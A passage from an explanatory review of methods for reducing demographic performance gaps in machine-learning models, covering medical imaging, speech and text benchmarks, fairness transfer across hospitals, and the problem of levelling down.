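The patient records also show a problem with Group DRO when base rates differ. Among patients aged 18 to 29, 0.7% died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that simply predicted the average death rate for each age group would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.041 for the younger patients and 0.170 for the older ones. Group DRO would give more weight to the older patients because of that difference alone, even though the ordinary model ranked patients equally badly in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73.

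One of the five versions corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the loss due to the base rate. It did the least damage when patients were grouped by age, but all five versions tended to reduce AUC, particularly for younger patients.

The study could have missed small improvements for patients aged 18 to 29. Only about 170 of the 24,638 patients in this group died, and the test set contained only some of them. The 95% confidence interval for the group's AUC ran from 0.64 to 0.80, so a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 would have been hard to detect. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that helping such groups may require more data, or data that better predict the outcome.

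### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on two large collections of chest X-rays. They trained an adversary to predict the group from the model's risk score and the true label, so this method is a form of conditional alignment applied to the output. They chose the settings for every method by worst-group AUC. None of the methods, including Group DRO, significantly beat ordinary training on data with equal numbers from each group.

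With a weight of zero on the adversary, the adversarial method is identical to balanced training. Raising the weight never improved any group's AUC, so the selection rule picked models with a low weight, which still had gaps in their error rates. Large weights closed the gaps but substantially lowered AUC. The same training runs would have counted as a success if models had been selected by the size of the gap.

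Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and an earlier evaluation had found it unreliable at identifying X-rays with no abnormality. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was only 54.3% on one of the two collections. A comparison based on such labels partly measures how well each method reproduces the software's mistakes.

### A tuned baseline on seven image data sets

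Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran the most thorough recent benchmark, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They compared ordinary training with 13 other methods on seven image data sets and tuned every method separately on each data set, including its optimiser and learning rate. This took more than 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

They chose the ordinary model by DTO and used it as a reference for choosing the others. For each method, they first looked for models that beat the reference for both groups on the validation data, and took the one with the smallest gap between groups. If there were none, they looked for a model that was better than the reference for the worse-served group but worse for the other. If there were none of those either, they accepted a model that was worse for both.

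The table shows the worst-served group's test score for four of the methods, averaged over five runs. The adversarial method is from Madras and colleagues. The augmentation method is RandAugment, which randomly changes the training images, such as by rotating them or altering their colours. Scores are AUC for the two skin data sets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k, and accuracy for the rest. The adversarial score on UTKFace is estimated from that method's overall accuracy and gap.

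| Data set | Groups | Ordinary | Adversarial | Group DRO | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| UTKFace | Race | 91.8% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| FairFace | Gender | 66.3% | 65.6% | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Facet | Gender | 64.3% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 64.9% |
| HAM10000 | Age | 84.7% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type | 88.4% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
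| Waterbirds | Background | 84.2% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The adversarial method raised the worst group's score on three of the seven data sets, and Group DRO did so on two. The largest gain from either method was 4.3 points, for the adversarial method on Facet, a collection of photographs of people. But the same method lost 3.0 points on HAM10000. On three data sets, the adversarial method raised the better-served group's score and lowered the other's, widening the gap it is meant to reduce. Group DRO lowered both groups' scores on five data sets.

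Augmentation takes no account of groups, but it matched or raised the worst group's score on every data set. It also widened the gap in accuracy or AUC on five of the seven data sets, because it helped the better-served group more. Tan and colleagues' claim that augmentation consistently improves parity is therefore not supported by their own figures for this gap. Augmentation is a good choice for raising the worst group's score, but not for making scores equal.

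Tan and colleagues found a small gain from Group DRO on Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues reported a large one, but the two studies define the worst group differently. Tan and colleagues score each background, land or water, whereas Sagawa and colleagues scored each combination of bird and background, such as waterbirds on land. A model can classify most pictures with a land background correctly and still misclassify most of the waterbirds among them.

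Tan and colleagues also warn against relying on Waterbirds as a test of fairness. Retraining only the last layer gave a worst-group score of 89.1% on Waterbirds, 4.9 points above ordinary training, but 62.5% on FairFace, 3.9 points below ordinary training. They suggest a misleading background may be easier to correct than the subtler differences between groups of people.

Tan and colleagues conclude that many methods for reducing bias don't reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model, and they single out augmentation as the exception. Their significance test adds little to that conclusion because, with 13 algorithms and seven data sets, two algorithms' average ranks must differ by about 6.9 places to count as significantly different. The individual scores are more informative, and they show both gains and losses for the adversarial method and Group DRO.

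### Pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. There is less evidence on how well fairness methods work for these models. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, noted that the field still lacked comprehensive fairness benchmarks for medical foundation models.

Tan and colleagues included some general-purpose models without training them on the tasks, among them CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it to written descriptions. They also tested FairerCLIP and SFID, two methods for removing bias from CLIP. Across the seven data sets, neither method raised the worst group's score by more than 1.9 points, and SFID lowered it by 5.6 points on FairFace. On CelebA, SFID narrowed the accuracy gap from 16.0 points to 13.7, but the worst group's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 66.4%.

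Larger models did not reliably reduce the gap either. In the LLaVA family of models, which answer questions about images, the average gap grew from 3.9 points with 7 billion parameters to 7.3 with 34 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap was widest in the smallest model and narrowest in the mid-sized one.

*The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on two speech-based detectors of cognitive impairment, using data from 2,058 people. Both detectors build on pretrained speech models and use recordings of up to 30 seconds to classify the speaker as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Before any correction, the true positive rate was about 46% for people over 80, compared with 77% to 83% for younger groups.

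Adversarial training changed the main gaps only slightly. Frequency reweighting, which gives more weight to examples from rarer groups, improved results most consistently. It raised the true positive rate for the oldest group to 59.4% with one detector and 55.1% with the other. Oversampling raised that rate by about 4 percentage points with the first detector but did little for the second. If the test set has the same mix of ages as the full data, it contains about 145 people from the oldest group, so a change of 4 points corresponds to roughly six people.

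Every Mandarin speaker in these recordings has mild impairment, so a model could learn to give that diagnosis to anyone who speaks Mandarin. Haghbin and colleagues therefore could not use this data set to judge fairness for Mandarin speakers, and used a separate, balanced set of Mandarin recordings instead.

Fairness methods have had similar problems in speech recognition. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) examines how pretrained models represent individual speech sounds. It concludes that existing methods leave ample room for improvement and that researchers need to know more about where in the model the unfairness arises.

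Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) report a more favourable result in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*. They argue for separating information about the speaker from information about the words, instead of using an adversary to delete the speaker information. To measure how much the two overlap, they used speech software to generate 28,800 recordings of 120 sentences, each read in 24 voices and ten styles. Their method adds a small network to a frozen speech encoder and trains it to represent words, voice and style along separate directions. This cut the overlap between words and voice by 72% and roughly halved the gaps between groups.

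Every voice in this collection reads every sentence, so the speaker's group is unrelated to the words spoken. This makes group and words easier to separate than in recordings of real conversations, where people from different groups often talk about different things. The added network was also trained partly on the synthetic recordings.

For text, *RobustDebias* (2026) modifies distributionally robust optimisation to reduce bias in language models. It reports much lower stereotype scores than ordinary training, which did well on standard benchmarks. These scores measure a model's tendency to make certain associations, such as linking an occupation with one gender. They don't show whether the model makes fewer mistakes for the group on which it performs worst.

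### A favourable case: stroke detection

FAST-CAD (November 2025), the stroke-diagnosis system that combines gradient reversal with Group DRO, is one of the strongest reported successes for either method. Sha and colleagues divide people into 12 subgroups by age, gender and whether they are sitting or lying down. They removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows overall AUC and the gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served subgroups.

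| Version | AUC | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.5% | 3.1 |
| Without the adversary | 90.3% | 5.6 |
| Without Group DRO | 91.5% | 5.9 |
| Without the joint framework | 89.2% | 6.5 |

At face value, the two methods work much better together than separately. If the last row is a version with neither method, adding either one alone narrows the gap by less than a point, while adding both narrows it by 3.4 points. Overall accuracy also rises, so there is no apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

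The data make this an unusually easy test. The first version of the paper described 243 subjects, and the revised version describes 2,430 simulated ones. Sha and colleagues generated their faces and movements with the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and their voices with speech synthesis. In each of the 12 subgroups, half the subjects have had a stroke and half are healthy, give or take one person. These equal base rates remove the main conflict between plain alignment and accuracy. The simulation also determines who has had a stroke, so the labels contain no diagnostic errors. Data from a hospital's own patients would have neither equal base rates nor error-free labels.

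The gaps are also hard to distinguish from chance. The smallest subgroup, women over 60 who are lying down, has 74 members, so its AUC of about 91% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. If the true AUC were 92.5% in all 12 subgroups, the usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC implies that the highest and lowest measured AUCs would still differ by 6 or 7 points on average, even with all 2,430 subjects in the test. None of the four gaps in the table is larger than that. The comparison between versions is more reliable than each gap alone if all versions were tested on the same subjects, but the paper gives no margin of error for the gaps.

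In a second set of experiments in the paper, the AUC without the adversarial network is 89.3%. The table gives 90.3% for what seems to be the same change, so the adversary adds an estimated 2.2 or 3.2 points, depending on which figure is used.

Sha and colleagues also trained new classifiers to predict the group from the finished features. Accuracy for gender fell to 50.0%, which they describe as random. But about 60% of the simulated subjects are men, so a classifier that always answered "male" would be right about 60% of the time. Unless the 50.0% figure is the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women, it is not evidence that gender is hidden.

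The FAST-CAD paper also reports a test on 860 participants recorded at home with ordinary cameras. The full system's AUC was 85.1% overall and 81.9% for the worst subgroup, well ahead of three earlier systems. Those systems differ from FAST-CAD in much more than their approach to fairness. The published comparison doesn't include a version of FAST-CAD with ordinary training, so it can't show how much of the lead comes from the adversary or Group DRO.

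### Turning up the adversary

In their October 2026 hate speech study, Talukdar and colleagues vary the strength of the adversary and keep the rest of the system the same. The gap is the largest difference between targeted groups in how well the words that most influence the model match those that people marked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Macro-F1 measures how well the model classifies posts, with equal weight for each of the three labels.

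| Adversary strength | Gap | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.737 |
| 0.3 | 0.037 | 0.738 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.739 |
| 1.0 | 0.024 | 0.733 |

The gap at the strongest setting was half the gap at the weakest, and classification got worse only at the strongest. Talukdar and colleagues give slightly different scores in an appendix, where macro-F1 falls from 0.745 to 0.733. The strongest setting therefore lowers the score by either 0.4 or 1.2 points, which is small in both cases.

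The steady fall is better evidence than a single comparison, since four results are unlikely to land in the expected order by chance. But it concerns the quality of explanations, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model's errors became more equal between groups. Talukdar and colleagues stress that fair explanations and fair predictions are different goals.

### Why single papers and benchmarks disagree

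**Tuning.** A new method looks better against a poorly tuned baseline. In Talukdar and colleagues' paper, ordinary training of RoBERTa, the language model they build on, reaches 69.2% accuracy in the main comparison and 74.8% in the experiment that removes parts of the system. Their full method reaches 76.3%, which is about 7 points above the first figure and 1.5 above the second.

Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and fairness, and that the best optimiser depended on the data set. They criticise studies that fix such settings for every method. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares its own method with Group DRO, gradient reversal and others, using the same learning rate and batch size for all models. It chose the strength of its own penalty using validation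 data. The shared learning rate may suit some of the methods better than others.

**Selection by luck.** Trying many settings and keeping the best also produces gains that disappear on test data. If 50 settings are equally good and each validation score has a standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2.2 points too high on average. In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, models with a retrained last layer beat ordinary training for both groups on the validation data of all seven data sets, but on the test data of only two. The same groups gained or lost on both validation and test data in four of the seven data sets for Group DRO, and in three for the adversarial method. Small groups make the problem worse because their scores are the noisiest.

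New systems often combine several methods. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) adapts pretrained speech recognisers to different accents with a four-part training loss that includes Group DRO. An improvement from the combined loss wouldn't show that Group DRO was responsible. Showing that would require an experiment that removes one part at a time, like Sha and colleagues'.

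Sha and colleagues used data with equal base rates, and Shamsaie and Modarressi used shared sentences. Each choice suits the method because it removes an obstacle that real data usually contain. Zong and colleagues give a related explanation for the flat results in their benchmark. Most methods target one source of bias, such as a shortage of examples or a misleading correlation. Real medical data can combine several of these with wrong labels, and a method that corrects one may do nothing about the others or make them worse.

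An average over many data sets can also hide a method that works well for one kind of problem. The adversarial method's 4.3-point gain on Facet might be repeatable, even though its average gain across the seven data sets was only about 0.3 points. Tan and colleagues chose not to analyse the sources of bias in each data set because several were usually present at once, so developers can't use their results to predict whether a new data set will behave like Facet or like HAM10000.

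## Does fairness achieved on one population carry over to another?

Developers usually measure a model's performance gap between demographic groups on patients like those in the training data. When hospitals elsewhere use the model on different patient populations, a gap that training had closed can reappear.

Suppose a model gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 100 and flags scores of 50 or more. At hospital A, ill women's scores are spread evenly from 45 to 70 and ill men's from 40 to 90, so the model misses 20% of each group. At hospital B, a different scanner lowers every score by 5 points, and the model misses 40% of ill women and 30% of ill men. The gap appears because a larger share of the women had scores just above the threshold.

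A different mix of patients can have the same effect. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones. If half of the ill women and half of the ill men have severe disease, it detects 80% of cases in both groups. At a hospital where only 10% of ill women but half of ill men have severe disease, it detects 68% of cases in women and 80% in men.

A change in disease rates affects fairness less. Parikh and colleagues prove that conditional alignment still holds after such a change if the distribution of features within each label and group stays the same. Plain alignment does not, because each group's overall distribution depends on the proportion of people who are ill, which has changed. Even when conditional alignment holds, the groups' overall error rates can diverge. The earlier odds model misses 20% of ill people and falsely flags 10% of healthy ones. If 30% of each group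 is ill, it misclassifies 13% of each group. If 60% of older people and 10% of younger people are ill, it misclassifies 16% of older people and 11% of younger people.

### A test across six collections of X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on about 357,000 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, two from Bethesda and one each from Stanford, Alicante and Hanoi. The collections differ widely. For example, a collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Alicante images and 28.4% of the images in one Bethesda collection.

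The models detected a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any finding. Yang and colleagues grouped patients by age, sex, race, and sex combined with race. They compared ordinary training with balanced sampling, Group DRO, gradient reversal, a conditional version of it, and averaging the network's weights during training. They measured the gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the model missed.

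On the Boston data, ordinary models' miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Methods such as group DRO and gradient reversal could close that gap with a similar overall AUC. However, on the "no finding" task, models with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger differences between groups in calibration (how well predicted risks match actual rates).

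Those gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' gaps in Boston with their gaps elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with patients grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung with patients grouped by both sex and race. It was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in another three. AUC carried over much better, with a high correlation in every combination.

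Some of this inconsistency may come from the test set, which merged the five outside collections. About 98% of the images of people over 80 came from Stanford and Alicante, compared with fewer than 60% of the images of young adults, so a gap between age groups in the merged data partly reflects differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same 117 models separately at two hospitals. At the second hospital, the median difference in false alarms between race groups was 6 per 100 images, half the difference at the first, and it was significant in only 54 of the 117 models.

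Yang and colleagues also split a change in the gap into its parts:

gap at B = gap at A + rise in group 1's error − rise in group 0's error

One ordinary model, trained at Stanford to recognise X-rays without findings, had almost no gap between women and men there (−0.1 points). In Boston, it wrongly cleared ill women 3.9 points more often than at Stanford and ill men 0.8 points more often, which opened a gap of 3.2 points (figures are rounded). The formula shows which group's performance fell more, but not why, and it requires labels from the second hospital.

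Yang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each data set, which would correct for a scanner that simply lowers every score. A hospital that keeps the developer's threshold would not have this correction, so it might see larger gaps than they found.

### Choosing a model before seeing the new population

Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the training hospital. They first discarded models whose overall AUC was well below that of the best ordinary model. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was on outside data than the smallest gap any candidate had there. They averaged this excess over 42 combinations of outside data set, task and grouping.

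Yang and colleagues found that fairness carried over best when they chose the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group, as judged by a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap on the original population. They also compared training methods, taking the model with the smallest original gap from each, and gradient reversal had the lowest average excess gap.

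Jones and colleagues argue that alignment can raise accuracy only when a bias in the training data is absent where the model is used. For example, a model that infers age from an X-ray can use the link between age and disease in Boston, but that link may be different in Hanoi. Zong and colleagues found no method that performed significantly better on unseen data than ordinary training, but they measured gaps in ranking accuracy rather than in missed cases.

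The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence for the low-encoding rule. A rank test on 42 results for each rule can't give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, even if every result for one rule beats every result for the other. So the test apparently compared 1,000 bootstrap resamples of each rule's average, and drawing more resamples would shrink the p-value without adding patients. With 1,000 resamples each, a p-value of 10⁻⁹³ means the low-encoding rule had the smaller excess in about 77% of random pairings of these resamples. If the two averages were independent, their difference would be less than one standard error. The same calculation gives about 80% for gradient reversal against ordinary training. Comparing the rules within each of the 42 combinations would be more sensitive and could still favour low encoding.

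Later studies have mostly tested the reasoning behind the rule rather than the rule itself. Parikh and colleagues object that features can reveal a patient's group because the disease is more common in that group. The low-encoding rule would therefore penalise even a perfect model, unless encoding were measured separately among ill and healthy people. An adversary without access to the true label penalises a perfect model in the same way.

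A model may also encode information that its predictor barely uses. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a June 2026 study of nine pretrained models, predicted sex from their features with an AUC of 0.942. Removing the sex information by linear adjustment lowered the AUC for detecting findings by less than 0.001 on average. Removing the top three patient characteristics together lowered it by 0.026 without detectably narrowing the gaps for sex or age. These tests used only Boston patients and linear predictors, so they cast doubt on the proposed mechanism but don't show how the rule performs elsewhere. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a study of privacy in similar models, cites earlier work to caution that gaps need not carry over between sites and that removing demographic information doesn't guarantee fairness.

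Models pretrained on broad data still need local tests. When Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero on the Alicante images in 2025, its miss rate differed by more than 20 percentage points between young adults and people over 80 for 45 of 48 findings.

### A bound on the gap at a new hospital

Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, adapted the Ben-David bound to limit how much a gap can grow. Consider the difference between two groups' false positive rates. Let D₀ be the distance D, as defined earlier, between healthy members of group 0 at hospital A and healthy members of group 0 at hospital B. D₁ is the same distance for group 1. With unlimited data, and if the set of predictors H includes one that flags no one, the bound simplifies to

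gap at B ≤ gap at A + D₀ + D₁

The proof compares the model with a predictor that flags no one. A healthy person is falsely flagged exactly when the two disagree. By the definition of D, the rate of disagreement can change between hospitals by at most D₀ in group 0 and D₁ in group 1, so the gap in false-alarm rates can grow by at most D₀ + D₁. The same argument works for missed cases, with a predictor that flags everyone.

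The joint error J, which alignment could not control in the earlier bound, disappears here because everyone in each comparison has the same true label. Schumann and colleagues keep a joint-error term in their theorem for equalised odds, but applying the argument separately to healthy and ill people makes it unnecessary. Their bound gives a small group's distance the same weight as a large group's, whereas ordinary domain adaptation matches whole populations and so can appear to succeed while matching a minority poorly.

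In the scanner example, if H contains every threshold, the distance is 0.2 for ill women and 0.1 for ill men. The bound therefore allows a gap of 30 percentage points, but the actual gap is 10 because both miss rates rose. The theorem's correction for finite samples is even larger than the one in the Ben-David bound. It is about 125 percentage points for linear predictors on 99 features with 100,000 people in each sample.

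Schumann and colleagues also base a training method on the bound. It adds one penalty for differences between groups and another, the transfer penalty, for differences between the old and new domains. They assume a small labelled sample from the new domain is available. In their experiments, the "domains" were sex and race in one data set, and they tested whether fairness between men and women helps to achieve fairness between white and non-white people, or the reverse. On the Adult data, with 50 people from each sex, penalising only the race gap left a gap of 6.1 points in false positive rates between men and women. Penalising only the sex gap left 3.5 points, penalising both left 2.0, and adding the transfer penalty left 0.8. With 1,000 people from each sex, the transfer penalty no longer helped.

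The full method gave the smallest gap in 13 of 16 comparisons on Adult and COMPAS. This result is optimistic because each gap is the smallest that any penalty weight achieved in the new domain. The comparisons also involve a new attribute rather than a new population.

### Aligning sources and groups together

Fair domain generalisation addresses a harder case, where developers have several labelled sources but no data from the place where the model will be used. It aligns features across sources, such as hospitals, so that the model doesn't depend on one hospital's scanner. It also aligns them across demographic groups.

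Aligning features across data sources can conflict with aligning them across demographic groups. Suppose an enlarged heart looks the same at every hospital but is easier to see in men, while a second sign of disease is equally visible in both sexes but varies with the scanner. Source alignment favours the first sign, and group alignment favours the second. Enforcing both exactly could remove both signs from the features, unless the encoder can correct for the differences.

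Aligning features across both populations and demographic groups can also fail if each alignment pools data over the other category. Suppose hospitals A and B have equal numbers of ill patients, and 80% of those at A are older, compared with 20% at B. A model detects illness in 90% of older and 40% of younger ill patients at A, and in 40% of older and 90% of younger ill patients at B. Its overall detection rate is 80% at each hospital and 80% in each age group, so neither pooled comparison shows the 50-point gap between age groups within each hospital.

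Lian, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Domain Generalization*, align groups separately within each source and label. Their bound on the gap in an unseen population has three parts. The first is the information that predictions contain about the group, given the label and source. The second is the information they contain about the source, given the label and group. The third is the distance between the new population and the training mixture, measured for each combination of label and group. Training can reduce the first two but not the third, which Lian and colleagues call "uncontrollable".

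The information terms can be large even after good alignment, because the bound divides them by the share of the rarest combination of label and group. With two groups and two labels, the group term is

√(2 I(A; Ŷ | Y, source)) / (4 × smallest share)

In the Adult data, about 3.7% of people are women with high incomes, so an information value of 0.001 would add 30 percentage points to the bound.

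The experiments tested models on hairstyles, age groups or types of toxic comment missing from the training data. The table shows accuracy on these unseen domains and the equalised odds gap, averaged over labels and pairs of groups, in percentage points.

| Training | Hair colour: accuracy | Gap | Facial expression: accuracy | Gap | Toxic comments: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 14.2 | 62.8% | 15.0 | 82.4% | 17.8 |
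| Source alignment | 89.6% | 13.5 | 69.8% | 15.2 | 87.4% | 18.8 |
| Group alignment | 79.4% | 13.8 | 59.4% | 14.8 | 81.4% | 15.5 |
| Both | 88.7% | 8.2 | 68.9% | 8.4 | 86.3% | 9.7 |

Source alignment raised accuracy but did little to narrow the gap, while group alignment alone lowered accuracy and narrowed the gap only slightly. Using both cut the gap by more than 40% on all three tasks and lowered accuracy by about a point compared with source alignment alone, so accuracy and fairness conflicted only mildly here. However, Lian and colleagues seem to have chosen the balance between the two using results from the unseen domain, which a developer wouldn't have. Their domains are also subsets of existing data sets, which may differ less than two hospitals do.

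### What the guarantees assume

*Fairness-Aware Domain Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) allows the link between group and label to change in the new population, but assumes that the chance of a positive label for a given input and group stays the same. Its theorem shows that the demographic parity gap in the new population is at most the average gap in the source populations, plus √2 times the distance from the new population to the nearest source, plus √2 times the largest distance between any two sources. Distance is measured as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

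That limit is too low. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups, and half of each is ill in every source. In the new population, everyone in one group is ill and nobody in the other is. A perfect model's parity gap rises from 0 to 100 points, but the formula allows at most 66, so the distance terms need a larger multiplier.

*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) instead calculates the largest gap in any population within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data. It holds the share of each combination of group and label fixed, so the result doesn't cover demographic parity when disease rates change. Equalised odds is less affected because it depends only on how the model treats people within each combination. The distance is averaged over everyone, so a rare combination can change far more than a common one. In the simplest version, a combination that makes up 1%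 of the data can move 100 times as far as the overall limit.

| Guarantee | What must hold in the new population | What checking it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional alignment (Parikh and colleagues) | People with the same label and group look the same | Labels and groups from the new site |
| Bound on the new gap (Schumann and colleagues) | Each combination of label and group has similar features at both sites | Labels and groups from the new site |
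| Changing link between group and label (Zhao and colleagues) | The chance of a positive label, given the input and group, stays the same | Labels and groups from the new site |
| Source and group alignment (Lian and colleagues) | Each combination is close to the training mixture | Labels and groups from the new site |
| Worst-case certificate (Ehyaei and colleagues) | Each combination stays within the chosen distance | Labels and groups from the new site |

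As with the earlier bounds, a hospital that has these labels can measure the gap directly, but getting enough of them is difficult. With 500 ill patients in each group and miss rates near 20%, a 95% confidence interval extends about 5 percentage points on either side of the measured gap. If 3.4% of images show a collapsed lung, as in Boston, finding 500 cases takes about 15,000 images per group. At Alicante's rate of 0.3%, it takes about 170,000.

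Unlabelled images can give an earlier but ambiguous warning. Before anyone confirmed a diagnosis, staff at hospital B could notice that the model's scores were lower than at hospital A. The scanner could be the cause, but scores would also be lower if fewer of hospital B's patients were ill.

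## When a gap closes, has the worst-off group gained?

A gap can close because the worse-served group gained, or because both groups lost and the better-served group lost more. The size of the gap doesn't show which happened. In the screening example, the parity model cut the error gap from 14 points to 2 but left younger people slightly worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that most of the fairness methods they tested on photographs lowered accuracy for both groups.

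They trained large networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as eyeglasses or black hair, in the CelebA photographs. The two groups were people labelled male and everyone else. Because the methods came from different code bases, each was compared with its own ordinarily trained network. Each cell in the table gives two averages over the 13 attributes, the first for ordinary training and the second for the fairness method.

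| Method | Worst group's accuracy | Worst group's true positive rate | Gap in true positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 89.5% → 89.1% | 57.1% → 59.7% | 15.2 → 7.7 |
| Separate heads | 89.5% → 88.9% | 57.1% → 66.1% | 15.2 → 9.6 |
| Adversarial | 89.5% → 88.1% | 57.1% → 40.7% | 15.2 → 18.9 |
| Equality penalty | 90.1% → 87.9% | 61.3% → 52.3% | 12.5 → 3.8 |
| FairMixup | 91.4% → 86.4% | 72.9% → 44.3% | 8.0 → 3.6 |

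The equality penalty is added to the training loss and grows with the difference between the groups' average scores on pictures that show the attribute. It removed most of the gap in true positive rates, but both groups' rates fell, from 73.9% to 56.1% in the better-served group and from 61.3% to 52.3% in the other. FairMixup, which trains on blends of pictures from the two groups, had a similar effect. The adversarial method lowered both groups' scores and widened the gap.

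The result for separate heads, Wang and colleagues' method, depends on the measure. The worst group's accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but its true positive rate rose by 9 points. In a screening programme where missed cases matter most, that would be a gain. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy as the test because a model can raise its true positive rate just by flagging more people. They give no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest losses in accuracy could be due to chance.

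### Why the penalty has nothing to trade

A simple model makes errors on its training data, and a fairness penalty can move some of those errors from one group to the other. A large network that fits every training picture has no such errors to move, which is also why Group DRO needed regularisation. In the terms that Chen and colleagues used, the gap on new pictures then comes from the difference in variance:

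gap ≈ |variance in group A − variance in group B|

A penalty that compares errors on the training pictures can't detect this difference.

Such a penalty can still shrink the gap on new pictures by making the model worse. In the extreme case, a model that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. Replacing a random share s of a model's answers with "no" multiplies every true positive rate by 1 − s, and the gap shrinks by the same factor. With s = 0.5, rates of 80% and 60% become 40% and 30%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that penalties may do something similar by adding noise to the gradients.

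Random errors can't be the whole explanation, though. Shrinking the gap from 12.5 points to 3.8 by random replacement would have reduced the true positive rates to about 22% and 18%, far below the measured 56% and 52%. The analysis also treats each picture's single label as certain. If some labels are ambiguous, part of the gap on new pictures is noise rather than variance.

### Adding varied examples

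If variance causes the gap, the worse-served group needs more varied training examples. Zietlow and colleagues made artificial ones with a method called g-SMOTE. It uses an image generator that represents each photograph as a point in an abstract space. The method takes a photograph and a few of its nearest neighbours with the same label, picks a random point between them, generates a new picture from that point, and gives it the shared label. An adaptive version measures each group's accuracy on held-out pictures during training and adds pictures from the group with the lowest accuracy.

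On the 13 attributes, the adaptive version raised the worst group's accuracy, the measure the researchers recommend, from 90.1% to 90.4%. But the worst group's true positive rate fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, so the model missed more of that group's positive cases. The gap between groups in that rate widened from 12.5 to 14.3 points.

The gain was much larger with four groups defined by combining gender with the true label, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Group DRO. With 160,000 training pictures and 32 attributes, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between genders fell from 22.0 points to 12.3. Average accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Without the adaptive step, the worst group gained only 0.1 points, so it mattered here which pictures were added.

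### Equality as the only goal

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (also an author of the CelebA study) argue that levelling down follows from how researchers define success. They imagine a model that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. Its developers can flag more Black patients, starting with those whose predictions are least certain, until there would be too many false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which misses more cancers in white patients without finding any more in Black patients.

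Software that maximises accuracy under an equality rule often closes a gap partly by lowering the rate for the better-off group, because the rule doesn't specify the level at which the groups should be equal. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy only slightly, but each further change reduces it more. If the loss grows with the square of the change, closing a 20-point gap by moving each group 10 points gives a loss of 100 + 100 = 200 units, while raising the lower group by 20 points gives a loss of 400. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn, a common fairness toolkit, on the Adult data, it raised the rate for the disadvantaged gender and lowered it for the other.

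This is levelling down in a broader sense than in the CelebA study, because the disadvantaged group does gain. The objection is that the other group lost more than that gain required. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the pattern "strict egalitarianism by default", because few developers choose it deliberately.

Courts have sometimes accepted levelling down, which achieves equality by taking something away from those who have it. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than desegregate them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. In 2004, the House of Lords ruled against a British law that allowed detention without trial only for foreign terrorism suspects, and the government responded with powers that covered citizens too. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that such remedies treat people alike but leave the stigma and the original disadvantage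 in place. They consider levelling down harder to justify under EU non-discrimination law, which places more weight on people's actual opportunities. Neither case concerned error rates, so they don't settle how a court would treat a hospital that deliberately made a diagnostic model worse.

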